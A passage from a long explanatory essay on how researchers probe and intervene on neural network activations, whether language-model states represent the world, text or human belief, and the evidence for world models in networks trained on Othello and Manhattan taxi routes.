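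Another check is to probe a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing from text, but each word still has its own vector, so a probe can often do well. Hewitt and Liang found that one layer of ELMo, an early language model, was no better than a random baseline in part-of-speech accuracy. But its selectivity was much higher, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed what training added.

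These checks also have problems. Hewitt and Liang assumed that any success on random labels came from the probe alone. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes were applied to an untrained network, so part of it had come from the trained network's activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that random labels make the task unnaturally simple, because a word like "walk" has the same label everywhere, whereas in real English it can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity is therefore a rough guide, and it matters most when the same words appear in the training and test examples. This was less of a problem for Gurnee and Tegmark's latitude and longitude probes, which had to locate places whose names they had not been fitted to.

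Even a probe that passes these checks doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Activations preserve most of the information in the input sentence, so they contain nearly everything that anyone could work out from it.

*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) seems to have found information that a network had but failed to use. The network had to restore missing suffixes in Basque, and even when it chose the wrong suffix, probes could largely recover the information needed for the right one. In the English experiment, the information itself was often wrong when the network made a mistake. So the same kind of error can come from a state that holds the wrong information or from a state that holds the right information but isn't used by the rest of the network. The Basque result is less secure than the English one because its probes had two hidden layers and may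 have computed some of the information themselves instead of reading it from the network.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when several descriptions of a situation can all be decoded from the activations, a standard probe can't show which one the model uses. The result also depends on which description the researcher chooses. In a model trained on the board game Othello, for instance, labeling the pieces by color gave different results from labeling them by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

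### How interventions go wrong

Erasing one feature without changing others is hard, because features overlap. Suppose a probe for grammatical number has weights (1, 0) and a probe for tense has weights (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (2, 1), the tense score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Erasing number turns the activation into (0, 1), which lowers the tense score to 0.8. If the model then chooses a bad verb, either change may be the cause.

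Harding therefore requires that an intervention leave probe readings for other features roughly unchanged. Researchers can't test every other feature, so they choose the ones most likely to matter. They can also erase the same number of random directions and compare the damage.

An intervention can also produce an activation that no sentence would ever produce. Later layers may respond abnormally to it, and these effects can build up across layers. A change in the output then shows how the network behaves when disrupted, which may have little to do with how it normally works. Conversely, if another part of the network compensates for the erased information, the output stays the same even though the model had been using that information.

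Researchers can stay closer to normal conditions by copying an activation from another real input, as Feucht and colleagues did when they moved activations between month questions and sums. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that such swaps use only values the network reaches on actual inputs. But copying only part of an activation can still create a combination that no input would produce. Harding adds that the researcher has to assume the network processed the other input correctly. If it had misclassified a singular subject in that input as plural, the swap would insert the mistake.

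### Maps that can match anything

A bolder claim is that a network carries out an entire algorithm, with a state for each intermediate result. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. You see two pairs of pictures and have to decide whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. The obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. *B*₁: do the first two pictures match?
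2. *B*₂: do the last two pictures match?
3. Answer "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the same, and "no" otherwise.

To test whether a network works this way, a researcher needs a map that assigns one part of the activation to *B*₁ and another to *B*₂. If the input is two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning one, *B*₁ is "yes", *B*₂ is "no", and the answer is "no". The researcher then replaces the part assigned to *B*₁ with the same part from an input whose first pair is mismatched. In the algorithm, *B*₁ becomes "no", so the answer becomes "yes". The network passes if its answer also changes to "yes", and its score is the share of swaps on which it agrees with the algorithm. Networks trained on this task score well when the map can rotate the activation space, but researchers found no match when it could only assign whole neurons to each step.

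A more flexible map makes a match easier to find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps. Real language models roughly meet these assumptions.

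If every input has its own activation, an unlimited map can identify the input from the activation, like an enormous lookup table. After a swap, it can look up the algorithm's answer and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The algorithm is then in the map, just as a flexible probe can contain the grammar it was supposed to find.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They gave small Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks one accordingly. With a flexible map, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. However, the match was poor on names that the map had not been fitted to.

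This revives an old puzzle from Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that if a computation is only a mapping from physical states to program states, almost any object carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that even an odd map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child really uses the three steps above, she should also succeed with up and down arrows in place of faces. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms found with linear maps help predict how models handle variations on a task.

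The frog's problem also arises here. A network might follow the three steps but treat one particular mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception is more complicated but fits the network perfectly. Under that description the network never makes a mistake, just as the frog never does if its state means "fly or bee". To call the exception an error, we need a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit. The simpler algorithm might predict new cases better, or the network might tend to correct itself toward it.

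### What linear probes and maps can settle

Most researchers respond by allowing only linear probes and maps. This blocks the proof, because a linear map can't act as an unlimited lookup table. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress on the task. We might also expect models to favor linear encodings because each layer relies heavily on weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract.

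A linear probe can show that information is easy for a model to use, but an intervention is still needed to test whether the model uses it. Linear probes can also overfit. With activations of 4,096 entries, a linear probe can fit almost any labeling of 4,097 examples, so only its score on new examples counts. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

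The restriction to linear maps can also hide what a model does. Harding cites an experiment in which a nonlinear probe could still read a feature after researchers had erased everything linear probes could find. Some small networks store sequences in a way that no linear map captures. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, although some features, such as the months arranged in a circle, need a plane instead of a single direction. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that in realistic settings the directions for a concept line up only partly across contexts, and that probes transfer less well between contexts when the directions line up poorly. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing a map, but they advise using linear ones where there is independent reason to think the feature is linear.

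| Evidence | Information | Use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds on new examples | Yes, but the probe may do some of the work | No | No |
| It does much worse on random labels or an untrained network | Strengthens the case | No | No |
| Erasing the feature harms the output as predicted and little else | Indirectly | Yes | No |
| Swapping activations between real inputs changes the output as predicted | Indirectly | Yes, if the map is simple | No |
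| The probe misreads the feature when the model fails, and correcting the state corrects the output | Yes | Yes | Yes, given a standard for what the state should show |
| A matched algorithm predicts behavior on new kinds of input | Indirectly | Strengthens the case | Gives a reason to count exceptions as errors |

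## Whether the content is the world, the text or human belief

To call an internal state wrong, we need to know what it was supposed to get right. With grammatical number this is easy, since the state should match the subject of the sentence. Facts are harder. Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is" and an activation at "is" makes it print "Paris". Suppose also that interventions have confirmed that the model uses this activation to choose its answer. The activation could still be about any of these:

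- the world: Paris is the capital of France
- the text: "Paris" is what usually comes next, or what usually appears near "France"
- human belief: people think that Paris is the capital of France
- good answers: an assistant ought to reply "Paris"

Because Paris is the capital of France, people believe and write that it is, and developers want an assistant to say so. The fact, the belief, the text and the desired answer all agree, so a probe that finds one of them will find the others too.

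When people are wrong, whether a model's state is accurate depends on whether it represents the world or what people believe. Many people think that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, although goldfish can remember things for months. A state that makes a model print "three seconds" would be right about what people believe and wrong about goldfish. The same problem arises when the facts change and few people know. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model trained before the move goes on printing "Warsaw", which is wrong about Poland but still right about what people believe and write.

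Even within text, different patterns can support different answers. Williams thinks "Sydney" probably appears with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does. Yet in most texts, "Canberra" presumably follows the words "The capital of Australia is".

### What training selects for

One way to choose between these candidates is teleosemantics, the theory that a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, dates it to the work of Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s. On this theory, a frog that snaps at a bee is making a mistake because its state was selected to detect flies, which its ancestors ate to survive. The theory gives a less clear answer about whether the state represents flies or food, since either would explain why the state helped.

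Selection can also happen within one lifetime. Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts learning from feedback as selection because it preserves the behavior that led to good results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that training a language model is selection of this kind. The dispute is mostly about what training selects for.

### The vector grounding argument

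Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use teleosemantics to argue that some of a model's states are about the world. The problem in their title is how a model's vectors could be about anything except other vectors, without people there to interpret them. Their argument, which rests on the same two conditions in the final version of 2026, goes like this:

1. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so.
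2. Text carries information about the world, because its authors live in the world. A model trained on text therefore has states that carry such information.
3. Post-training for accuracy selects some of these states because they carry it.
4. So some of the model's states represent the world.

The chain in the second premise is long, but so are many of the chains that people depend on. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our thoughts are still about it because we learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even the form of sentences reflects the world. "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, lists Caesar's actions in the order they happened. Grindrod, who doubts the argument's conclusion, agrees that links through other people's language are no different in kind from many of our own. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede one substantial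 difference, that a text-only model depends entirely on such links.

The third premise concerns what developers reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they choose a set of prompts, including factual questions with only one true answer, and the model writes several replies to each. People rank the replies by criteria that usually include truthfulness. A separate network learns to predict the rankings and then supplies the reward for further training. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives the model the function of producing true statements, on top of its immediate function of predicting tokens. When it produces a false statement, it fails at that function, so the theory allows for error. The model's states don't have to be reliable to be about the world. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them little harm, but their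 alarm is still about predators.

Goldstein and Levinstein likewise draw on several leading theories of representation to argue that activations refer to things in the world and have truth conditions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models that have only learned to predict text. Their best case is a model trained on the moves of a board game. Keeping track of the board would help it predict the next move, so training might select an internal state because it tracks the board. They also consider prompts with worked examples, such as color words paired with numerical color codes. The examples set a standard of correctness that depends on the colors, and the model could acquire the function of meeting that standard for as long as the prompt lasts.

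The argument from games is hard to extend to ordinary text. In a record of legal games, the moves never break the rules, so predicting the text can't conflict with tracking the game. In text about goldfish, predicting the text often conflicts with tracking the facts about goldfish, and when it does, pretraining penalizes a model for not following the text.

### Images and bodies

On this account, giving a model a camera or a robot arm matters less than one might expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of these recordings would connect words with sights and movements in great detail, but it would still be predicting records of people's contact with the world, as a language model does.

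Coelho Mollo and Millière reach the same verdict on CLIP, a real network trained to match pictures with captions, because they see nothing in its training that would give it the function of being accurate about the world. Having a body isn't enough either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Whether the robot finds the apple has no effect on the language model's weights, so the model's states gain no new function. They also think that text-only chatbots can meet both of their conditions, so they conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient.

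The verdict on CLIP seems too harsh. If predicting moves can select for states that track a board, matching captions to images might select for states that track cats, because captions mention cats mostly when a cat was in front of the camera.

Newer robots are a better case for embodiment. The 2026 post mentions Google's Gemini Robotics, which is trained on images and language together with records of the robot's own position and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training selects at least some states because they help the robot act successfully, and that a language model merely connected to a robot's controls would lack states selected in this way.

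### Truth or the rater's approval

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses the same theory to reach a different conclusion. It argues that the activations of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning shifts the activations toward representing human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their judgments of the model's output.

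The claim about pretraining fits the penalty, which depends only on which token came next. Fine-tuning that rewards agreement with raters could favor a state that tracks the raters' beliefs over one that tracks the truth. Suppose that raters judge 100 claims. They accept 90 true ones and 4 false ones, and they wrongly reject 6 true ones. A state that tracked the truth would agree with the raters on 90 claims, while a state that tracked their beliefs would agree on all 100.

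A defender of world content could point out that "small dark thing" also fits the frog's state better than "fly" does, since the state responds to every small dark thing. Teleosemantics still prefers "fly", but only because catching other small dark things did the frog's ancestors less good. By contrast, a language model gets just as much reward for a false answer that the rater believes as for a true one.

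In the best reply, Williams argues that fine-tuning tends to remove bad answers because of what is wrong with them. A careful rater looks up how long goldfish remember things and rejects "three seconds" because it is false. The truth then helps explain the reward, but only through what the rater comes to believe. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes a similar point against world content: truths reach the model only through the people who supply its text and feedback, and those people can distort them.

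I think the case for belief is the stronger one wherever human opinion alone decides the reward. It is weaker where a program decides the reward. If developers reward code for passing tests, the code has to run, whatever anyone believes about it, so teleosemantics supports content about what the code does. Geography questions with an answer key fall in between, because a person wrote the key and may have made a mistake.

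Hattiangadi and Schoubye regard all training as token prediction. In their view, any implicit beliefs a model had would be about correlations between tokens.

The ICML paper also argues that a system can understand without having states directed at the world. If so, a model whose states represent human beliefs rather than the world could still understand what it reads, and the dispute over what the states represent matters less than it seems.

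### A connection borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is genuine selection but denies that it connects the model to the world. A frog's state is about flies, and a frog that misses flies goes hungry, so the state is about the same world that selects it. A language model, by contrast, is selected for producing acceptable language. The raters who judge its text have dealt with the world themselves, but the model receives only a number reflecting their verdict on a piece of text. The connection to the world is therefore the raters' own, and the model has it only through them.

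Cojocariu's other argument is about causes. The frog's state stops when the fly is taken away. Real fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, because people who had seen fires wrote about them, but the model has never responded to a fire. Cojocariu calls this causal ancestry without causal coupling and compares the model to a map drawn from other maps. To show the difference, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers' language soon adapts, since going outside without protection would kill them, but the model keeps recommending going outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

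Cojocariu describes the model as a map of Earth carried to Mars, but a map of Earth still represents Earth on Mars. The example shows that the model is out of date, but a model can be out of date and still be about the world, just as a 1985 atlas is still about Germany. If representing something required present contact with it, most human thoughts about Napoleon would not be about him either.

A better version of the objection is that people who learn about Napoleon from books already have concepts of men, horses and wars that they or their teachers formed through contact with such things. They build on these concepts, just as Harnad's child builds "zebra" out of "horse" and "stripes". A text-only model has no concepts that it formed this way, but it learned from people who have them, so Cojocariu has to explain why the contact must be the system's own. Cojocariu's explanation is that grounding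 is something an organism achieves through lived experience, and that language only coordinates with it. Anyone who thinks that a state can represent without experience will reject that starting point.

Cojocariu also agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that adding a camera isn't enough, but for a different reason. An organism learns through a series of encounters that matter to it, whereas a network processes huge batches of data in parallel, whether they contain words or pictures.

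### When a matching structure counts

The circles of months and maps of cities suggest a different basis for content, called structural correspondence. It is a way of pairing internal states with things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. If *f* pairs each state with a thing, then

whenever *a* stands in relation *R* to *b*, *f*(*a*) stands in relation *S* to *f*(*b*)

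For a map of cities, *R* might be closeness between activations and *S* closeness on the ground. *R* and *S* can be quite different relations, as long as the pattern is the same.

The standard objection is that such matches are too easy to find. Suppose you take three coins of different weights and pair the lightest with Marseille, the next with Lyon and the heaviest with Paris. "Heavier than" now exactly matches "north of", but the coins don't represent France. Philosophers have discussed versions of this problem since at least 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman raised one against Bertrand Russell. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the objection, so they treat structure as at most one ingredient of content.

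Williams answers that a correspondence counts only if the system exploits it, meaning that the match helps explain why the system succeeds. The usual example is the rat's brain, in which certain cells become active in particular places and cells for neighboring places have strong connections. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain runs through these connections to find a short way to a goal. If the connections matched the maze less well, the rat would get lost more often.

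A system can exploit a match only if two conditions hold. First, its processing must be sensitive to the relation between its states. Neurons might differ in color, and their shades might happen to match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. Second, the match must be with something relevant to the system's success. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain could by chance match distances between asteroids, but the asteroids don't explain how the frog catches flies.

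Some evidence points to sensitivity in language models. Williams discusses work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found that a model answering a question about Poland's capital adds a particular vector in certain layers, after which "Poland" changes to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed other prompts could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, so adding this vector is at best part of how the model finds capitals.

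Relevance to success is harder to establish for a model that only takes in and puts out text. Its representations of colors and capitals may match the world only because word statistics do, and the match with the statistics may be what explains its success. Williams replies that the explanation depends on the model's task, and that its training history determines the task. A base model's task is to produce probable text, so it still succeeds if it answers "Warsaw" after Poland's capital moves to Kraków. The same answer is a failure for a chatbot also trained to be truthful, because its task is to answer correctly.

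Even a base model might rely on internal representations that match the world. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the correct capital and change it to a likely mistake. But it could also go straight from the words in the prompt to the likely mistake, and we can't tell which it does from its task alone.

### A model of appropriate texts

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a language model as a whole represents, treating it like a city map or a physicist's equations for a pendulum. People use these to draw conclusions about the city or the pendulum. Ruyant concludes that norms of appropriate use determine what a map or model represents. Resemblance alone doesn't determine it, since an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. The user's intentions don't either, since someone who tries to get around Brussels with that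 map is misusing it.

By this standard, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts. Its makers define the class when they filter the training data and fine-tune the model. If the input is "Venus is a" and the output is "planet", the output stands for an English word rather than a kind of astronomical object. Talking to a chatbot is then a kind of fiction, in which the model helps the user imagine how a certain conversation would go. Ruyant denies that the model has the function of tracking truth.

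Ruyant gives three reasons, none of them strong, for denying that language models represent the world directly. The first is that tokens are often fragments, such as the "und", "es" and "ired" of "undesired", which stand for nothing in the world. But a word can name something even if its parts don't, as "Paris" names the city although the letter P stands for no part of it. The second is that developers train the models on texts, whereas a model of molecules learns from data about molecules. But whether training on text can give a model content about the world is the point in dispute. The third is that developers call them language models, but the name is weak evidence of what they represent.

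The appeal to norms can also support the opposite conclusion. Developers reward accuracy and offer chatbots as a way to get facts. Ruyant considers it a misuse to treat the output as a description of the world, even if vendors encourage this. But Ruyant also accepts that makers and established practice set the norms, so if people widely use chatbots to get facts, that use might be appropriate.

Ruyant's conclusion about the whole model is also compatible with parts of the model representing other things. A program that writes realistic weather reports represents a class of reports, but it might track a temperature in order to write them.

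### What an experiment could decide

These positions imply different answers in the two hard cases. In the goldfish case, assume that the training texts and the raters mostly repeat the false belief.

| Position | The model prints "three seconds" | The model prints "Warsaw" after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, on a chatbot trained for accuracy | Its state is wrong about goldfish | Its state is wrong about Poland |
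| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, on a base model | Its state is right about the text | Right until the texts change |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, on a fine-tuned model | Its state is right about what people believe | Right until people hear the news |
| Cojocariu | Its state is not about goldfish, so only people can be wrong about them | Its state is not about Poland, so only people can be wrong about it |
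| Williams | A failure if the task is to be truthful, a success if it is to produce probable text | The same |
| Ruyant | A bad specimen if the makers' norms require accuracy | The same |

The model prints the same words in every row, so its answers alone can't show which position is correct. Giving it a search engine would not help much. It might find an article about the move and print "Kraków", but that information would still come from text that somebody wrote.

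Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a language model relies on a match with the world or with word statistics. Researchers would adjust the model's activations for countries and cities in two ways, first to match the real capitals more closely and then, separately, to match which names occur together. Australia and Nigeria would be useful test cases, because "Sydney" and "Lagos" are probably mentioned with them more often than their capitals are. If the first adjustment improves the model's performance more than the second, that is evidence that the model relies on a match with the world.

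Chen and colleagues took a step in this direction with an experiment that moved cities' decoded locations toward or away from their true ones. Williams points out that they left out the comparison with word statistics. They also scored the models by whether their answers were true, but the models had only learned to predict text and should have been scored by how probable their answers were.

The proposed experiment would not separate truth from belief. Williams would count a chatbot's true answers as successes, but if training selected for the raters' approval, the successes are the answers the raters approved. Researchers would have to vary the training, for example by fine-tuning copies of one model with groups of raters who hold different false beliefs. If the internal state that guides the answers shifts to match each group's mistakes, it is tracking what the raters believe. If it still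 matches the facts, and the model learns a separate adjustment for what each group will accept, there is a stronger case that the state represents the world. Experiments that implant false facts through training come close to this test.

If teleosemantics is true, examining a finished model could not completely settle what its states represent. Two models could have identical weights even though one was rewarded for matching the facts and the other for matching its raters' beliefs, which all happened to be true. The theory might then assign their states different contents, and a researcher would need the training records to tell the models apart.

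Cojocariu goes further and holds that no language-based test could distinguish a grounded system from one that has mastered language well enough. In that case, the model's bad advice on Mars isn't evidence either, because every position in the table predicts that a model won't learn about Mars without new information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a model's representations match none of our concepts. A model's training is very unlike a human life, so the model may track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but that people have no word for. For instance, an internal state might respond to claims that are either true or written in the style of an encyclopedia. A probe for truth and a probe for what people believe would both do well on this state, but neither would identify what it represents.

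## World models in transformers trained on games and routes

Coelho Mollo and Millière's best case for representation in a network trained only to predict was one trained on board game moves. Researchers have built several such networks, and others trained on taxi directions and planetary orbits. These networks are much smaller than the models behind ChatGPT and produce no English, but the researchers know everything about the domain. For example, a given list of moves leads to exactly one correct board, whatever anyone believes.

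### What counts as a world model

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" has no precise definition. In the minimal sense, a world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of a domain and that the system uses to produce its behavior. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera pictures into motor commands. The network uses a world model if it first computes a state that corresponds to the robot's position on a floor plan, and that position is enough to determine the commands. They also require that the state not follow trivially from the data or the task. If the camera filmed a floor plan with a moving dot on it, finding the plan inside the network would be no surprise.

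Many researchers also want a world model to be globally coherent or useful for planning. Global coherence means that the parts fit together across the whole domain and that the system treats a situation as the same however it came about. Use for planning is central to the older sense of the term in robotics and reinforcement learning. *World Models* (2026), a survey, defines a world model in this sense as a predictive model of how an environment changes, including how it responds to an agent's actions. In the best-known example, *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a large network to predict an agent's surroundings, then a small one that used the large one to choose actions.

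A commuter can meet the minimal definition without meeting either of the other two. She may know which turns are possible at every corner on her way home, yet not realize that the bakery she passes on Mondays is the same one she passes from the other side on Fridays. Even if she realizes this, she may not be able to work out a new route when a bridge closes.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the center. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

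In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. The network received no rules and no board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization doesn't explain this accuracy, because a version trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still erred only 0.02 percent of the time.

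Li and colleagues then fitted probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares, while probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 percent. On a network with random weights, the probes with a hidden layer were wrong about 25 percent of the time, so the probes alone can't account for the low error on the trained network.

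To test whether the network uses its internal board, the researchers changed it. Suppose it is black's turn, and three squares in a line contain, in order, no disc, a white disc and a black disc. Black may play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. The researchers then change the activations until the probe reads the middle disc as black, but keep the list of moves the same. If the network relies on the internal board, it should stop predicting the move, unless another line makes it legal.

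Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of this kind. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted every missing or wrong move. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. In another 1,000 tests, on boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network can't have learned a response to a position that never occurs.

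### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda described probing instead for whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes with these labels were right on up to 99.6 percent of squares, compared with at most 75 percent for probes with black and white labels.

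The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *s* be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *c* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn, so

color = *s* × *c*

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add *s* and *c* in any proportion but can't multiply them, and no weighted sum gives the right answer in all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication. The network has no need to, because the rules are the same for both players.

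The right labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding one vector to the activations, and the average error was 0.10, slightly lower than with the older method. They could also erase a disc. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and found the board layout in all of them, so the result isn't limited to one small network.

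From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, which doesn't fit the idea that it first works out the board and then derives the moves. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal, so there may be a shortcut that needs only part of the board. The network evidently also uses the board at that stage, because editing its internal representation of late positions still changed its predictions as expected.

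### A bag of heuristics

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a summer research program, looked at how the network computes the board. Under one rule, roughly, if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". The rule is often right because a disc on A4 tends to capture its neighbors, but it also fires when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and later layers then correct the mistake. The researchers' best guess was that the network adds up a great many such local rules, though they couldn't exclude a compact algorithm alongside them.

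The model worked out legal moves from the board in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, and three of the later layers contained neurons that detected 75 percent of these patterns almost perfectly, each tied to one particular square. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves.

Readers of the report replied that a transformer could hardly track the board any other way. A person updates the board after each move, which may take 60 steps in a row, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It can't update the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is finished in a layer too late to start on the next one. So the network has to run many partial checks in parallel. An ordinary Othello program would also look like a mass of local checks to someone who saw only the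 processor's operations.

The heuristics critique and the board edits are compatible. The critique concerns how the network computes the board state, and the edits show that the network represents that state and uses it, which is enough for a world model in the minimal sense. The critique matters for reliability. A short program that applies the game's rules never makes an illegal move, while a network that adds up thousands of fallible heuristics can go wrong in a rare position where several of them fail together.

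### Ninety-nine percent legal turns

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that researchers had been using tests that are too easy. Their example is a seven-column version of Connect-4 in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

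They proposed two better tests, based on a theorem about simple machines from the 1950s. Two situations are the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A game with only two columns, A and B, each three squares high, is enough to show how the tests work:

- **Compression.** The openings "A, B" and "B, A" lead to the same position, with one disc in each column. A network passes if it accepts the same continuations after both. If it accepts "A, A" after one opening but not after the other, it has failed to treat them as the same state.
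- **Distinction.** The openings "A, B" and "A, A" lead to different positions. The next move can be A or B in both, so a test of single moves finds no difference. But "A, A" is a legal continuation only after the first opening, because after the second it would put four discs in column A. A network passes if it accepts the continuation in the first case and rejects it in the second.

A language model gives every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens had a probability above 1 percent.

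They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was a sequence of tokens that gave the starting point, the destination and then the directions, such as "north" or "southwest". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. One transformer learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time. The first usually found the shortest route between two points that had not appeared as a pair in its training data.

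On compression, the network trained on random walks scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. On distinction, the random-walk network did almost perfectly, and the others again did poorly. Vafa and colleagues also had a program reconstruct a map from each network's routes, keeping the real intersections and adding a street only when a route required one. The random-walk network's map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across half a neighborhood. The network's errors alone didn't seem to explain this, because correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate produced a much better map.

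The same weakness appeared when the networks had to take detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 percent of the turns with other legal ones, the network trained on shortest routes completed only 69 percent of its rides validly. When they replaced 75 percent, it completed none, while the network trained on random walks completed 74 percent. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

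The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did better, scoring well on both compression and distinction. This is evidence that it represents a board and that its representation is globally coherent. A version trained on championship games did poorly on both and failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so a network trained on their games can predict moves well without learning which ones are legal.

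### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers* and came to a different conclusion about its map. They computed a vector for each intersection by averaging the activations from rides that had reached it and subtracting the overall average. On new rides, they could identify 99.6 percent of intersections from the activations with at least 90 percent accuracy. This result alone settled little, because Vafa and colleagues' probe had already found the taxi's intersection 99 percent of the time in the same network. The earlier study had not tested whether the network uses this information.

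Beckmann and colleagues supplied one by moving the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one turn away from the same destination but in different directions. When the taxi was at X, they changed the activation *a* by subtracting the vector for X and adding the vector for T:

*a*′ = *a* + 1.5 *u*_T − 1.5 *u*_X

If the network relies on this record of its position, its next turn should be the one that leads from T to the destination. In 200 such scenes, the network made that turn 93 percent of the time. It never did so without the change, and did so 8 percent of the time with the vectors of random intersections. In a larger test that covered most of the map, the change worked in more than half the scenes for 94 percent of intersections.

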